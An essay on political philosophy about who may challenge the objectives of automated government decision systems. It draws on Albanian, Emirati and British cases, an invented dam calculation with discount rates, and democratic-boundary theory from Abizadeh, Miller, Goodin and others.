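# Who may challenge an AI administrator's objectives: non-citizens, future generations and nonhumans

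## What it means to challenge an AI administrator's objectives

Governments use software to sort, score and sometimes decide cases that officials once handled by hand, such as who receives a benefit, which visa application needs a closer look and which firm wins a public contract. An AI administrator is an automated system that makes or directs government decisions in pursuit of stated objectives. Its operators set its objective, which includes a goal, such as cutting flood damage, and choices about whose welfare counts, how much weight it gets and how much to discount benefits and harms that arrive later.

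Many of those affected by an AI administrator are not citizens of the state that runs it. Some live in other countries, some will be born long after the decision, and some are animals. Citizens of a democracy can dispute their government's aims, at least indirectly, through elections, but the others mostly cannot. Whether they should be able to object formally to an AI administrator's objectives is an old political problem about membership and representation, but here somebody has to write the government's aims down as weights and numbers.

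### Decisions and objectives

The definition covers systems that direct decisions as well as systems that make them, because many governments still have an official sign the final document. In *Algorithmic Rule*, a collection of essays on automated administration in Sweden and elsewhere, Vinge and Fjaestad (2025) doubt that the signature changes much. They argue that people tend to trust what a machine produces, and that an individual employee often finds it difficult or impossible to reject the system's proposed decision. If that is right, a system that only recommends can be an administrator in practice. How often staff overrule it needs to be checked office by office.

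Suppose a benefits system turns down a claimant because its record of her income is wrong. She can dispute that decision while accepting the system's purpose. Someone who challenges the objective argues that the system has the wrong goal or leaves somebody out. That argument can succeed even if every decision follows correctly from the instructions. Some faults fall between these two cases. One chapter in Vinge and Fjaestad's collection, for example, concerns a miscoded algorithm that placed children in Gothenburg's schools. Repairing such code can change many decisions at once without changing the objective.

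The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a reason to keep the levels apart. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he asks when anyone may properly govern other people by algorithm. He mainly has online platforms in mind, but his conditions also apply to the state: the power must aim at justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and be held by people with the authority to use it. A system can do well on procedure and badly on ends. The claimant with the wrong income figure has, roughly, a grievance about procedure, whereas a village that a flood-defence formula values at nothing has a grievance about ends, which careful procedure cannot resolve.

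A challenger may also have to find out what the objective is. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence defines an AI system as one that works "for explicit or implicit objectives". *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a policy paper for European Movement Albania, gives an example of how implicit objectives can cause trouble. A procurement model that learns from past tenders in which corruption went undetected will keep favouring the same suppliers, whatever its stated purpose.

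### Automated government today

Public bodies in the Netherlands and other EU countries have used AI to allocate social aid or screen people for eligibility, with discriminatory results. Brojka writes that the institutions were able to trace how the systems had reached those results, explain this to citizens and then remove the systems. Her summary makes the repair sound smoother than it was in the best-known Dutch case, the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority wrongly accused families of fraud and they waited years for redress.

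Visa triage directly affects non-citizens. From 2015 the British Home Office used a "streaming tool" that graded visa applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality. Red applications received closer scrutiny. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British charity, challenged it in court with help from the legal campaign group Foxglove. Both organisations were in Britain, while most of the people the tool graded lived abroad.

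Albania has the most famous case, though perhaps the least substantial. Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named it minister of state for artificial intelligence and announced that it would oversee public procurement to rid tenders of corruption. Brojka considers the announcement political communication, bordering on public relations. She understands that the state's information agency will buy a different AI system for tenders, though the agency had not answered her questions. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that the prime minister presented Diella to the UN General Assembly in September 2026 as a way to make services more accessible and the state more accountable.

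A formal challenge to an AI administrator need not challenge its objectives, as the lawsuit over Diella shows. The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, says she agreed to appear as an assistant on the portal, not as a minister, and is seeking €1 million in compensation. According to Τα Νέα's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), the administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to proceed. Bisha's claim rests on her own likeness, so an Albanian who thought the procurement system was pursuing the wrong aims would need other grounds.

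The United Arab Emirates has gone further, at least in its announcements. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. In April 2026 he announced a plan to move half of government sectors and services within two years to agentic AI, meaning software that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him as promising "autonomous execution and decision-making". The first agents, launched that May, had more limited uses. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes tools that help purchasing teams, check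 tax data, fetch information for service staff and manage IT support.

The Cabinet AI Advisor, which UAE ministers approved in September 2026, is a closer case. Its 32 specialised advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each proposal before the Cabinet and make recommendations (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*). At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with the support of agentic AI, but the announcement does not specify how much of that work the software will do. A week later, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, who oversees the wider project, spoke of using agentic AI "to shape policies and decisions" (WAM, *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase*, 2026). The minister in charge of carrying out the project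 has insisted that the technology "does not replace people" (Zawya, *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*).

Neither government has announced that a machine will choose its aims, and no other state is known to have done so. The evidence is thin because most of it consists of official statements meant to impress. But the Emirati advisers measure each proposal against "national priorities" and draw on an approved set of sources, which suggests that people still set the aims. Even so, the distinction between advising on aims and choosing them can be unclear. An adviser that scores a project's social impact needs a rule about whose impact to include, and a minister who reads the score may never see that rule. Vinge and Fjaestad warn that choices that belong in a democratic assembly disappear from view in this way when engineers make them as technical ones.

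### An invented example: the dam

In this invented example, an AI administrator adds up the gains and losses from each proposed public work and approves any project whose total is above zero. One proposal is for a dam, which is worth +100 to the country's citizens. It is worth −60 to foreigners who live downstream, because less water will reach their fields, and −1,000 to people living in 100 years' time, when the reservoir will have silted up and the dam will have become dangerous. It also harms the animals in the river, but there is no agreed unit for measuring that harm.

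Before the administrator can add the future loss to the rest, it needs a discount rate, the yearly percentage used to give later benefits and harms less weight than present ones. At a rate *r*, a loss of 1,000 in 100 years counts today as 1,000 / (1 + *r*)^100, which is about 52 at 3% and about 370 at 1%.

| Whose welfare counts | Discount rate | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | none needed | +100 | build |
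| Citizens and foreigners downstream | none needed | +40 | build |
| Citizens and future people | 3% | +48 | build |
| Citizens, future people and foreigners | 3% | −12 | do not build |
| Citizens and future people | 1% | −270 | do not build |
| Citizens, future people and foreigners | 1% | −330 | do not build |

The engineering, crop losses and arithmetic are correct in all six totals, yet half of them lead to approving the dam and half to rejecting it. Anyone who may challenge the list of those who count, or the discount rate, can change the decision without disputing any facts about the river.

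At a discount rate of 3%, the dam still goes ahead if only the foreigners or only future people are added to the calculation. Adding both stops it. A group might therefore win its challenge and be counted without changing the outcome, because the outcome also depends on who else is counted. The discount rate matters too. With citizens and future people included, the dam goes ahead at any rate above about 2.3%. Adding the foreigners raises that threshold to about 3.3%. Economists argue over rates within that range, so a seemingly technical dispute can decide whether the dam goes ahead.

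The table leaves out the animals. A program that adds up its figures therefore counts the harm to them as zero, though nobody has openly decided that it should. If citizens and future people count at 3%, any figure above 48 for the harm to the river's animals would stop the dam.

### Mattering, being counted and having standing

People who argue about such cases often run separate ideas together. A being has moral importance if what happens to it matters for its own sake. It is counted if the objective includes its interests. It has standing if it holds a recognized entitlement to bring a formal challenge that the deciding body must answer. (Courts use the word more narrowly, for their own test of who may sue.)

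Each of these can occur without the others. The farmers downstream matter morally on almost any view, but an administrator that counts only citizens gives their interests no weight. A citizen's infant child is counted but cannot file a complaint. A construction company that loses an Albanian tender can file one, although few people think a company matters for its own sake, apart from the people who own it and work there.

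That animals matter does not by itself show that they should have standing, because someone could hold that including them in the sum is all their importance requires. But others decide how much weight each group gets in that sum. Suppose the administrator gives the foreigners a tenth of a citizen's weight. Their loss of 60 then enters as 6, the total at 3% falls from +48 to +42, and the dam is still built even though they were counted.

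Poor data can have a similar effect even when an objective weights everyone equally. Vinge and Fjaestad point out that people who own more gadgets, or who drive instead of taking the bus, generate more data. The system may then have far more information about what some people stand to lose than about what others do.

Standing to challenge only single decisions is also of little use to people the objective doesn't count. If the farmers bring a case against the dam under an objective that covers only citizens, the reviewer will check the sum, find +100, and dismiss the case. The farmers need standing to contest the objective itself, which is the entitlement in dispute.

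### The powers a challenge may carry

Granting standing does not settle how much a challenger can do with it. The main possibilities, from weakest to strongest, are these:

1. To complain. The operators must register the objection and answer it, though a short refusal will do.
2. To receive reasons. They must disclose the objective that the system applied, including who counted and at what discount rate, in terms the challenger can follow.
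3. To force a review. Someone with authority over the objective must examine it afresh and either defend it or change it.
4. To suspend a decision. Nothing goes ahead until the challenge is over.
5. To vote on an amendment. The challenger takes part in rewriting the objective.

Some of these already exist for challenges to single decisions. The EU's AI Act provides for an explanation to people affected by a public body's decision if the body used a system that the Act classes as high-risk. But Brojka notes that a system may fall outside that class if it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares work that a human later reviews. If Vinge and Fjaestad are right that officials seldom reject a system's proposals, this exemption could remove the duty to explain from systems that in effect make the decisions.

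Albanian procurement law has a similar form of suspension. Amendments made in 2024 allow the digital complaint system to use AI to freeze a tender and unfreeze it according to the response to a complaint. This power is strong, but it applies only to the tender in question. A losing bidder can halt the purchase of a bridge but cannot use the same procedure to argue that the state should buy ferries instead.

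The ranking is rough. If the farmers downstream could vote on the dam administrator's objective but made up a twentieth of the electorate, they would probably lose every time. The power to suspend would be worth more to them, since it would give the citizens a reason to negotiate. Suspension also reduces the citizens' benefit. At a 3% discount rate, each year of delay takes about 3 off their +100. If any one person among millions could stop any project, the administrator would build very little, even of what nearly everyone affected wants. It therefore makes sense to ask about each power separately. A person could hold that every affected being should at least have someone to complain on its behalf, but that only members should vote.

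### Why the groups differ

Non-citizens can speak for themselves. The farmers can write a letter, hire a lawyer, work out their own losses and correct the administrator's figures. But they lack membership, and with it the vote and often any recognized place to send the letter. A foreigner who lives in the country and obeys its laws also has a different claim from one who lives across the border and is affected by the state only through a falling river. The all-affected principle would give a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, so under it this difference matters less than the harm.

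The future people who inherit the dam will not be able to object until it is a century old, when suspension or review will be of no use to them. Any challenge made in time has to come from a proxy acting on their behalf, who has to guess what they will want. The dam may even affect who is born, because it changes where people live and whom they meet. The discount rate also matters more to future people than to any other group. At 3%, a loss in 100 years counts for about a twentieth of the same loss today, so a calculation can include future people and still give their losses very little weight.

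Animals and ecosystems cannot file a claim now or later. A proxy for the farmers can ask them what they want, and future people will eventually judge what their proxy did, if only in history books. A proxy for the fish has to rely on what biologists can observe of their health and behaviour. People disagree about whether the river even has interests of its own to represent, or matters only through the creatures that live in and beside it.

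AI systems are a disputed fourth case. Unlike fish or future people, a language model can draft a competent complaint in seconds, but nobody has established that it has any interests for the complaint to protect. The fluency of the text is poor evidence of such interests, because the model learns from human writing and its operator can instruct it to object to anything. If standing depended on the ability to state a grievance, an operator could run a thousand copies of a model and all of them would qualify, while fish would not.

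## Only citizens, or only people under the system's rules, may challenge

The simplest rule would let only citizens challenge an AI administrator's objective, just as elections already reserve the final decision on a government's aims for its citizens. Whether that rule is defensible depends on who belongs to the demos, the set of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision. Philosophers call this question the boundary problem. A people cannot settle it by voting, because someone would first have to decide who may vote.

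Valentini, in *Who Should Decide*, lists three main answers to the question of who should have a say in a decision: everyone it affects, everyone subject to it, or people who share a nationality, a society or a culture. She reports that the third answer has less support than the other two. Defenders of a citizens-only rule do not have to rely on it, though, because their best argument is about what equal self-government needs in order to work.

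### Why citizens might keep control of the objective

The political theorist Sarah Song treats political equality as part of what democracy is, and solidarity as something that helps sustain it. Both need a stable group. A citizen who is outvoted on a dam this year accepts the result partly because she can hope to win on schools next year. People who pay into the same treasury and use the same courts also have some reason to trust one another with the next decision. Song objects that a demos of everyone a decision affects or coerces would be too large and unstable to support equality and solidarity. Its membership would change with each decision, and for a rule on carbon emissions it might include most of the world.

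The other argument for this restriction is self-determination. A people that governs itself chooses its ends as well as its means, and it may choose ends that foreigners find selfish or silly, such as keeping a valley empty when a reservoir would feed more people. If outsiders could rewrite the objective, citizens would bear the burden of someone else's plan. This argument assumes that the citizens chose the ends. If engineers picked the objective's weights and no parliament ever saw them, as Vinge and Fjaestad fear, a government can hardly cite its people's choice as a reason to exclude foreigners.

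Having a lot at stake in a decision does not obviously entitle someone to make it. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, points out that job applicants do not sit on the committee that chooses between them, and workers at firms bidding for a public contract do not help award it, though their livelihoods may depend on the result. He thinks people can demand that whoever decides give their interests due consideration, which sometimes means consulting them and, more rarely, including them in the deciding body. He also doubts that giving them a vote reliably helps, because if they are a minority, the majority may carry on as before or even harden its position against them.

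These examples are not enough to support a citizens-only rule. A rejected job applicant can often bring a discrimination claim, and a losing bidder in Albania can trigger a freeze on the tender, though neither takes part in the decision. So someone could agree with Miller that outsiders have no right to help set an objective and still think the state should have to answer their objections.

An AI administrator worsens the worry about voting, because one objective governs many decisions. Suppose the farmers downstream of the dam win a vote to raise the weight on foreign losses. The dam stops, but the new weight also applies to every later road, port and power line, and the farmers will neither pay for those nor go without them. Miller offers a way round this by separating who decides from which territory and subjects they decide about. Oxford City Council can arrange rubbish collection but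 not health services, and he sees nothing obviously undemocratic in that. A state could likewise give the farmers a say on river works alone.

### What foreigners would have instead

Under a citizens-only rule, the farmers would rely mainly on their own government, which could protest, bargain or sign a river treaty in advance. The 1997 UN Watercourses Convention, for example, requires its members to notify their neighbours before carrying out works that may do them significant harm. Treaties are consistent with the case for a bounded demos, since each people binds itself through its own institutions. They can also arrange compensation for the dam. The citizens gain 100 and the farmers lose 60, so the citizens could compensate the farmers in full and still be 40 better off.

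Diplomacy fails people whose government is weak, hostile to them or has other priorities. A ministry might give up the farmers' water for a gas contract. The international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti therefore places a duty on the acting state. In 2013 he described sovereigns as trustees of humanity as well as of their own citizens. That state would have to hear affected foreigners and consider their interests, but it would still make the final decision.

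Even a state that honours this duty and considers the farmers carefully may still build the dam and take their water. The farmers' loss changes the result only if the objective also counts future people.

Due consideration also doesn't specify how much weight foreigners must get. An administrator that gives them a tenth of the weight it gives citizens has still considered them in some sense, and the farmers may never learn what weight it used unless they can complain and obtain reasons. The argument for including only citizens is much stronger for voting on the objective than for objecting to it.

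### Coercion as the ground for a say

Some outsiders have a stronger claim because the state uses force against them. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone whom a government's rules bind or coerce should be able to influence those rules. Miller himself finds this a better guide to membership than the all-affected principle. A government that backs a whole body of law with threats shapes the lives of the people under it and may dominate them. A voice and a vote give them some protection. The principle is usually understood to cover a country's residents but not its neighbours.

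Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, contends that it takes in foreigners too where borders are concerned. His argument is short:

1. A democratic state must justify its coercive power to everyone over whom it exercises that power.
2. A state that controls its borders exercises coercive power over foreigners as well as citizens.
3. It must therefore justify its border rules to foreigners as well as citizens.

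Good reasons alone don't justify a rule in this sense. Abizadeh distinguishes between a liberal and a democratic test: a law passes the liberal test if the state could justify it to everyone as free and equal, but it passes the democratic test only if the people under it can actually take part in making it. An enlightened autocrat's laws could pass the liberal test and fail the democratic one, and so could the laws of an AI administrator that weighed everyone's interests correctly but was accountable to no one.

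He cares about coercion because it damages autonomy. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, he holds that an autonomous person needs certain mental capacities, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence from the will of others. Coercion can leave the capacities and options intact, but it always damages the independence. For example, a slave who has a kind master and many options is still subject to the master's will.

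Abizadeh counts a person as subject to coercion if the state's agents are ready and authorised to use force should she try to cross the border, even if she never tries. Mexicans whom American guards turn back are subject to it, and so are Zambians who have never thought of going. But he would give the weakest rights of participation to foreigners to whom entry matters little, much stronger rights to those who need entry for a decent range of options, and perhaps the strongest to citizens.

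Defenders of national control usually answer by appealing to self-determination. The political theorist Michael Walzer, whom Abizadeh takes as his main opponent, thought that a people unable to close its borders could not keep its own character. Abizadeh replies that this assumes an answer to the disputed question of which people is the "self". He also argues that a border can exist without either side controlling it alone. People freely cross the border between Ontario and Manitoba, for example, under rules that both provinces share through federal institutions. Of the five justifications for borders that he finds most plausible, only the protection of a vulnerable minority is compatible with a state controlling its border alone, and only in limited circumstances.

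Even if this argument is right, it applies only to rules that coerce foreigners. It would give foreigners a say in the objective of a system that controls entry to a state, but not in how that state pays for its hospitals.

### Whether keeping people out is coercion

Miller, in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, argues that borders do not coerce foreigners. He distinguishes coercing people from preventing them from doing something. As Mendoza (2020) summarizes the argument in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, border controls stop a non-citizen from doing one specific thing, such as entering the country, but leave her other options open. If those options are good enough, the state has restricted her freedom without undermining her autonomy, and on Miller's view it does not owe her a say.

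In one of his examples, Jane tells Peter she will not join him if he goes to a particular Thai restaurant. This rules out one option, but nobody would say she has coerced him. In *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, Abizadeh (2010) changes one detail, and Jane now threatens to kill Peter or lock him up if he goes there. Peter can still eat anywhere else, but this is plainly coercion. The threat of force makes it coercive, and border controls also rely on force.

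Miller also imagines a landowner on a remote Scottish island who threatens to have trespassers shot. Most people will never want to land there, so it seems odd to say that the landowner coerces them all. Abizadeh answers that the law against murder coerces him, even though he is as unlikely to want to commit murder as to want to visit the island. That law, like much of the criminal code, only tells people what they must not do. If such laws needed no democratic justification, perhaps most of a state's laws would need none. He adds that Miller once made a similar argument against the economist Friedrich Hayek, that a threat coerces even a person who avoids the penalty by obeying.

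Abizadeh has the stronger argument about what coercion is, but it is less clear that being coerced is enough to entitle someone to a vote. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* proposes a narrower test, under which a state needs democratic approval only from people subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. Under this test, the United States would not need a Zambian's approval for a rule that might one day stop her at an American airport, because that rule hardly governs her life.

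But controls are harsher in practice than on paper. *Dangerous Daydreams* (Blog of the APA, 2024) accuses defenders of restriction, especially Miller, of imagining a world in which nobody resists. It points to the 2018 American policy of separating migrant children from the adults they were travelling with, which did more than prevent one specific thing.

The dispute makes little difference to the farmers downstream, because the dam takes their water without ordering them to do anything or threatening them. Abizadeh leaves open whether acts other than physical force can coerce, so a reader could stretch his definition to cover a state that deliberately cuts off a river. On the ordinary reading, though, the dam affects the farmers without subjecting them to coercion, so his argument gives them no vote. (He doesn't reject the all-affected principle, but says only that he can do without it.)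 The dispute does matter for an automated visa system, because border officers will use force to uphold its refusals. Abizadeh would give applicants a say in its objective, whereas Miller would ask only that somebody consider their interests.

### The British visa-streaming case

The case of the Home Office's streaming tool, which gave visa applications traffic-light grades, shows what foreigners can achieve against such a system without a vote. The tool could grade an application red because of the applicant's nationality alone. Relocate Magazine's *UK abandons racist visa algorithm* reports that government lawyers admitted during the litigation that there was a confidential list of "suspect" nationalities that automatically received a high-risk score.

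The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), the charity behind the 2020 challenge, argued that the immigration streaming tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010 and irrational under common law, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020).

Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* explains that the charge of irrationality concerned a feedback loop. Applicants of a listed nationality were more likely to be refused, and the Home Office then used the high number of refusals to justify keeping that nationality on the list. As a made-up example, suppose officers refuse 10% of applicants when they look quickly and 20% when they look closely. A country listed by mistake will soon have twice the refusal rate of an identical unlisted country, and that higher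 rate will seem to justify the listing.

No judge ruled on any of this. On 3 August 2020 government lawyers told Foxglove, which represented JCWI, that the Home Office would stop using the tool pending a redesign, and it did so from 7 August. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* says the department "caved in" before the hearing. BBC News' *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions* reports that the department said it had already been reviewing the tool and rejected Foxglove's description of the tool as "speedy boarding for white people".

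SCL, a British society for computing and law, reported that JCWI called the outcome the UK's first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision system. The challenge stopped the tool but set no precedent, so anyone who objects to a later system that uses nationality in the same way will have to argue the point again. The Home Office promised to look at unconscious bias and the use of nationality in the redesign, but none of the reported terms gave visa applicants a part in that work.

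The case depended on people in Britain. An applicant abroad with a refusal letter would have struggled to find out that a list existed. The charity had lawyers, a reason to watch the Home Office and a public to appeal to. EIN, an immigration-law information service, reported that the two groups set out to raise £20,000 for the challenge through an online appeal.

Allies like these choose which cases to take. They need a harm that their donors recognise and a domestic law that forbids it. Racial discrimination by a British ministry meets both conditions, but a foreign harvest lost to a dam whose calculations were correct may meet neither. Foreigners without an ally seldom leave a court file, so this one success doesn't show how many others had a good case and nobody to bring it.

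The charity also left much of the tool's purpose unchallenged. It objected to how the Home Office sorted people by risk. In its reported grounds, it did not dispute the department's right to sort them by risk, or question how much an applicant's wish to see her family should count against that risk. An applicant who raised those questions would have been challenging the objective, and equality law would have given her much less support.

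### Residents, colonized peoples and people not yet born

Excluding foreigners who live in a country is harder to justify than excluding those who apply to visit it. Carens (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, observes that permanent residents of democratic states now have almost all the legal rights of citizens except political ones. He argues that settled immigrants should have fairly easy access to citizenship, partly because people have a right to take part in decisions that affect their lives on an ongoing basis. A citizens-only rule does residents little lasting harm if they have that access, but if the state denies them citizenship, they can never challenge the objective they live under. Honohan (2023), in *Domination and Migration*, explains that this leaves them open to domination by the state because they cannot contest its decisions politically and it has more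 discretion over them than over citizens.

The difficulty is greatest in the Gulf. Foreigners far outnumber citizens in the United Arab Emirates, where the Cabinet AI Advisor assesses the social impact of each proposal. A citizens-only rule would exclude most of the people under the system, while the all-subjected principle would include them. The narrower test might exclude many of them, because they came by choice and so are not subject to the state involuntarily. That seems a good reason to doubt the test.

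Carens warns, however, that having a say is not enough. Some advocates of temporary migration would trade workers' rights for more permits, and he thinks this can be wrong even if the workers accept it, because "desperate people will agree to almost anything." An objective that offered migrants the same trade would be open to the same criticism, even if they had voted for it.

A deeper fault in the citizens-only rule is that the state decides who is a citizen. Until the 1940s, France treated most Muslims in colonial Algeria as subjects but not citizens. Under a citizens-only rule, they could not have challenged the aims of a government that policed them closely. Song and Miller need not accept this result, because they are defending a group of equals with shared institutions, and an empire that governs people without admitting them is not such a group. But then citizenship cannot be the basic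 test, because a state must offer it to the people it rules before it can fairly use it to exclude anyone.

The all-subjected principle readily gives colonized people standing, but perhaps in the wrong state. Miller notes that the principle takes a government's territory and powers as given and settles only who should have a vote. Many Algerians came to want a state of their own more than a share in setting the French state's aims. Even if an AI administrator in Paris had counted their interests perfectly, they could still have objected to being governed from there. Robert Goodin uses laws that reach abroad, such as bans on drug trafficking anywhere in the world, to argue that nearly everyone is subject to nearly every state. Miller's remedy for such laws, like Algerian independence, would limit the state's reach. States would stop making most of these laws and cooperate with one another,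 so that people would not need votes in many countries.

People not yet born can also come to live under rules they had no part in making. Suppose a parliament fixes the administrator's discount rate at 3% and requires a four-fifths majority to change it. Forty years later, three-quarters of voters could oppose that rate and still be unable to change it. Abizadeh is writing about borders, but part of his definition of coercion fits this case because it includes authorising force that the state's agents will use in the future. A sceptic can reply that nobody coerces a person who does not exist, and that once she is grown she will have a vote like everyone else. This is a good reply for an ordinary law, which her generation can repeal by a simple majority, but a much weaker one for an entrenched objective.

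Keeping the objective open to amendment would not solve the problem of the dam, although it is the easiest remedy and avoids having to guess what future voters will want. A later majority can change the discount rate but cannot undo a century of silt building up in the reservoir. The people who inherit the dam are also not subject to it in the sense that the all-subjected principle requires, because the dam imposes no rules on them. The principle therefore gives nobody a say on the basis of their loss of 1,000, even though it is the largest figure in the example.

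## Everyone whose interests are affected may challenge

Under the all-affected principle, a person can have a say because a decision harms her interests, even if the state making it never gives her an order. The farmers downstream of the dam qualify because it takes their water. The people who will inherit the dam, and perhaps the fish, also seem to qualify.

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to Justinian's code of Roman law, which held that all must approve what touches all alike. The rule originally concerned guardians who shared charge of one ward. The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the idea its modern form in 1970, arguing that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. He thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed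 its awkward results. Neighbours in one city might need votes on different things, one on schools and another on zoning. People who pay more tax might claim a bigger say. A Latin American friend had also told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

### Why the principle spreads to nearly everyone

The political philosopher Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that giving a say only to the people a decision actually affects doesn't work, even though it seems natural. Lagerspetz's *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015) reconstructs the argument with a simple case. A body has two options, one of which would change only A's situation and the other only B's. If it chooses the first, only A was entitled to vote, and if it chooses the second, only B was, so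 nobody can list the voters until the vote is over. The sensible repair is to include both A and B, and more generally everyone whom any of the options might affect.

But somebody chose which options to put on the agenda. The money for a dam could instead pay for a hospital in a town that nobody mentioned at the meeting, so that town also has an interest in the decision. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. He accepts that this means giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admits this is impractical and asks which feasible arrangements would come closest.

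He isn't worried about including too many people. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he argues that people with nothing at stake will vote at random and so won't affect the result. Lagerspetz tests this on a decision that affects 1,000 people but is open to a million others. Even if the million did vote at random, the gap between their yes and no votes would typically be about 1,000, and about one time in six they would outvote the 1,000 people affected, even if those people were unanimous. The 1,000 would also lose if just 50.1% of the million opposed them. Lagerspetz adds that real voters have prejudices, mistaken ideas about their own interests and opinions about how their neighbours should live.

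Frazer points out in *Including the Unaffected* that people with nothing at stake can be impartial without effort, which is why courts want judges and jurors who have no interest in the case. He would include such people in other political decisions too, provided those affected agree. Their impartiality might make them good judges of a challenge to an AI administrator, but it gives them no reason to bring one.

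An AI administrator makes Goodin's conclusion harder to avoid. When a ministry considers one dam, officials can ask who lives along the river. A change to an AI administrator's objective affects everyone in the path of later projects, as well as everyone who would have received a project if the objective had been weighted differently. Goodin had to argue that a legislature's agenda is open, but operators write an objective so that it can handle proposals they haven't seen.

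One way to shorten the list is to limit the deciding body's powers. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would include those affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. If the law confined an administrator to works on one river, its operators could name most of the valleys, fisheries and towns affected. The Emirati Cabinet AI Advisor, which assesses proposals across the whole of government, has no comparable limit. On this version of the principle, more people may challenge a system's objectives when the government gives it a wider remit.

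### Influence in proportion to stake

Another remedy is to admit nearly everyone but give most of them very little influence. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) propose that the weight of a person's vote on a decision should equal her share of the decision's total effect on everyone. They base this on autonomy, the idea that people should be authors of their own lives and at least co-authors of the decisions they have to share.

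They imagine three people voting on three questions. Each question matters enormously to a different person, who wants a yes, and very little to the other two, who want a no. With equal votes, each person loses two to one on the question that matters most to her. If votes are weighted by how much the question matters to each voter, she wins on that question and loses on the two she hardly cares about.

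We can apply the same rule to the dam, where the citizens gain 100, the farmers lose 60 and future people lose 1,000 before discounting. In the table, we treat each group as a bloc and assume for now that somebody can vote on behalf of future people.

| Who votes | Discount rate | Citizens | Farmers | Future people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens and farmers | none needed | 62.5% | 37.5% | no vote | build |
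| All three groups | 3% | 47% | 28% | 25% | do not build |
| All three groups | 1% | 19% | 11% | 70% | do not build |
| All three groups | 0% | 9% | 5% | 86% | do not build |

This is much better for the farmers than one person, one vote. If they make up a twentieth of the electorate, equal voting gives them 5% of the votes, while weighting by stake gives them 37.5%. Each farmer's vote then counts for about 11 times as much as a citizen's. The farmers still lose if every citizen votes against them, but winning over a fifth of the citizens' voting weight would give them a tie.

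Without that kind of persuasion, the vote adds nothing to a calculation of gains and losses. When every group votes as a bloc for its own interests, the dam wins exactly when the gains exceed the losses, with everyone weighted equally. Someone also has to do that calculation before the vote to allocate the votes. Future people's share of the votes runs from 25% to 86% depending on the discount rate, which is one of the things they would most want to challenge. Lagerspetz objects more generally that schemes for weighting votes assume people already agree on the issue, the interests at stake, the size of the effects and a fair way to balance them, whereas politics consists largely of disagreement about those matters.

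Another difficulty with a vote on the objective is that whoever frames the question determines the farmers' share of the stakes. Suppose the administrator will consider ten projects, each worth 100 to the citizens, and that two of them, both on the river, would each do the farmers 60 units of harm. If the question is whether to approve the objective as a whole, the farmers hold 120 of the 1,120 units at stake, or about 11%. If the question is how to treat river works, they hold 120 of 320, which is 37.5% again. Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, suggests that distant people might vote only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them, much as federal systems divide authority. That would favour the narrower question, and it resembles Miller's idea of limiting outsiders' say to particular subjects.

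Another reason for caution is that people have defended giving the rich more votes by arguing that those with more property have more at stake. Lagerspetz recalls that voters in Swedish and Finnish local elections once had between 1 and 100 votes each, depending on how much tax they paid. Angell and Huseby answer this argument by distinguishing the strength of an interest from the money involved. A poor community that would lose a site central to its way of life may have a stronger claim than a billionaire who would lose an investment, and they think an increase in autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They concede that some rich people would still end up with more influence than some poor people. Their answer also would not help if an AI administrator recorded every gain and loss as a sum of money, because it depends on measuring something other than money.

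Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would instead give everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions as they like, so a farmer could use all of hers on the river. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would give more weight to people who have less than justice entitles them to. Angell and Huseby object that this second scheme builds one theory of justice into the voting system before anyone has voted on it. Their objection resembles the complaint about engineers who settle an administrator's weights in private.

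### Complaints instead of votes

Much of the trouble so far comes from voting, which needs a list of voters before anyone knows the result. With complaints, nobody has to be listed in advance, because a person can come forward after the decision and show what it did to her. The farmers could do this easily. The town that never got its hospital would find it harder, because it would have to show that it would have received funding for one under a different objective. It might manage this if the operators let it rerun the calculation with other weights.

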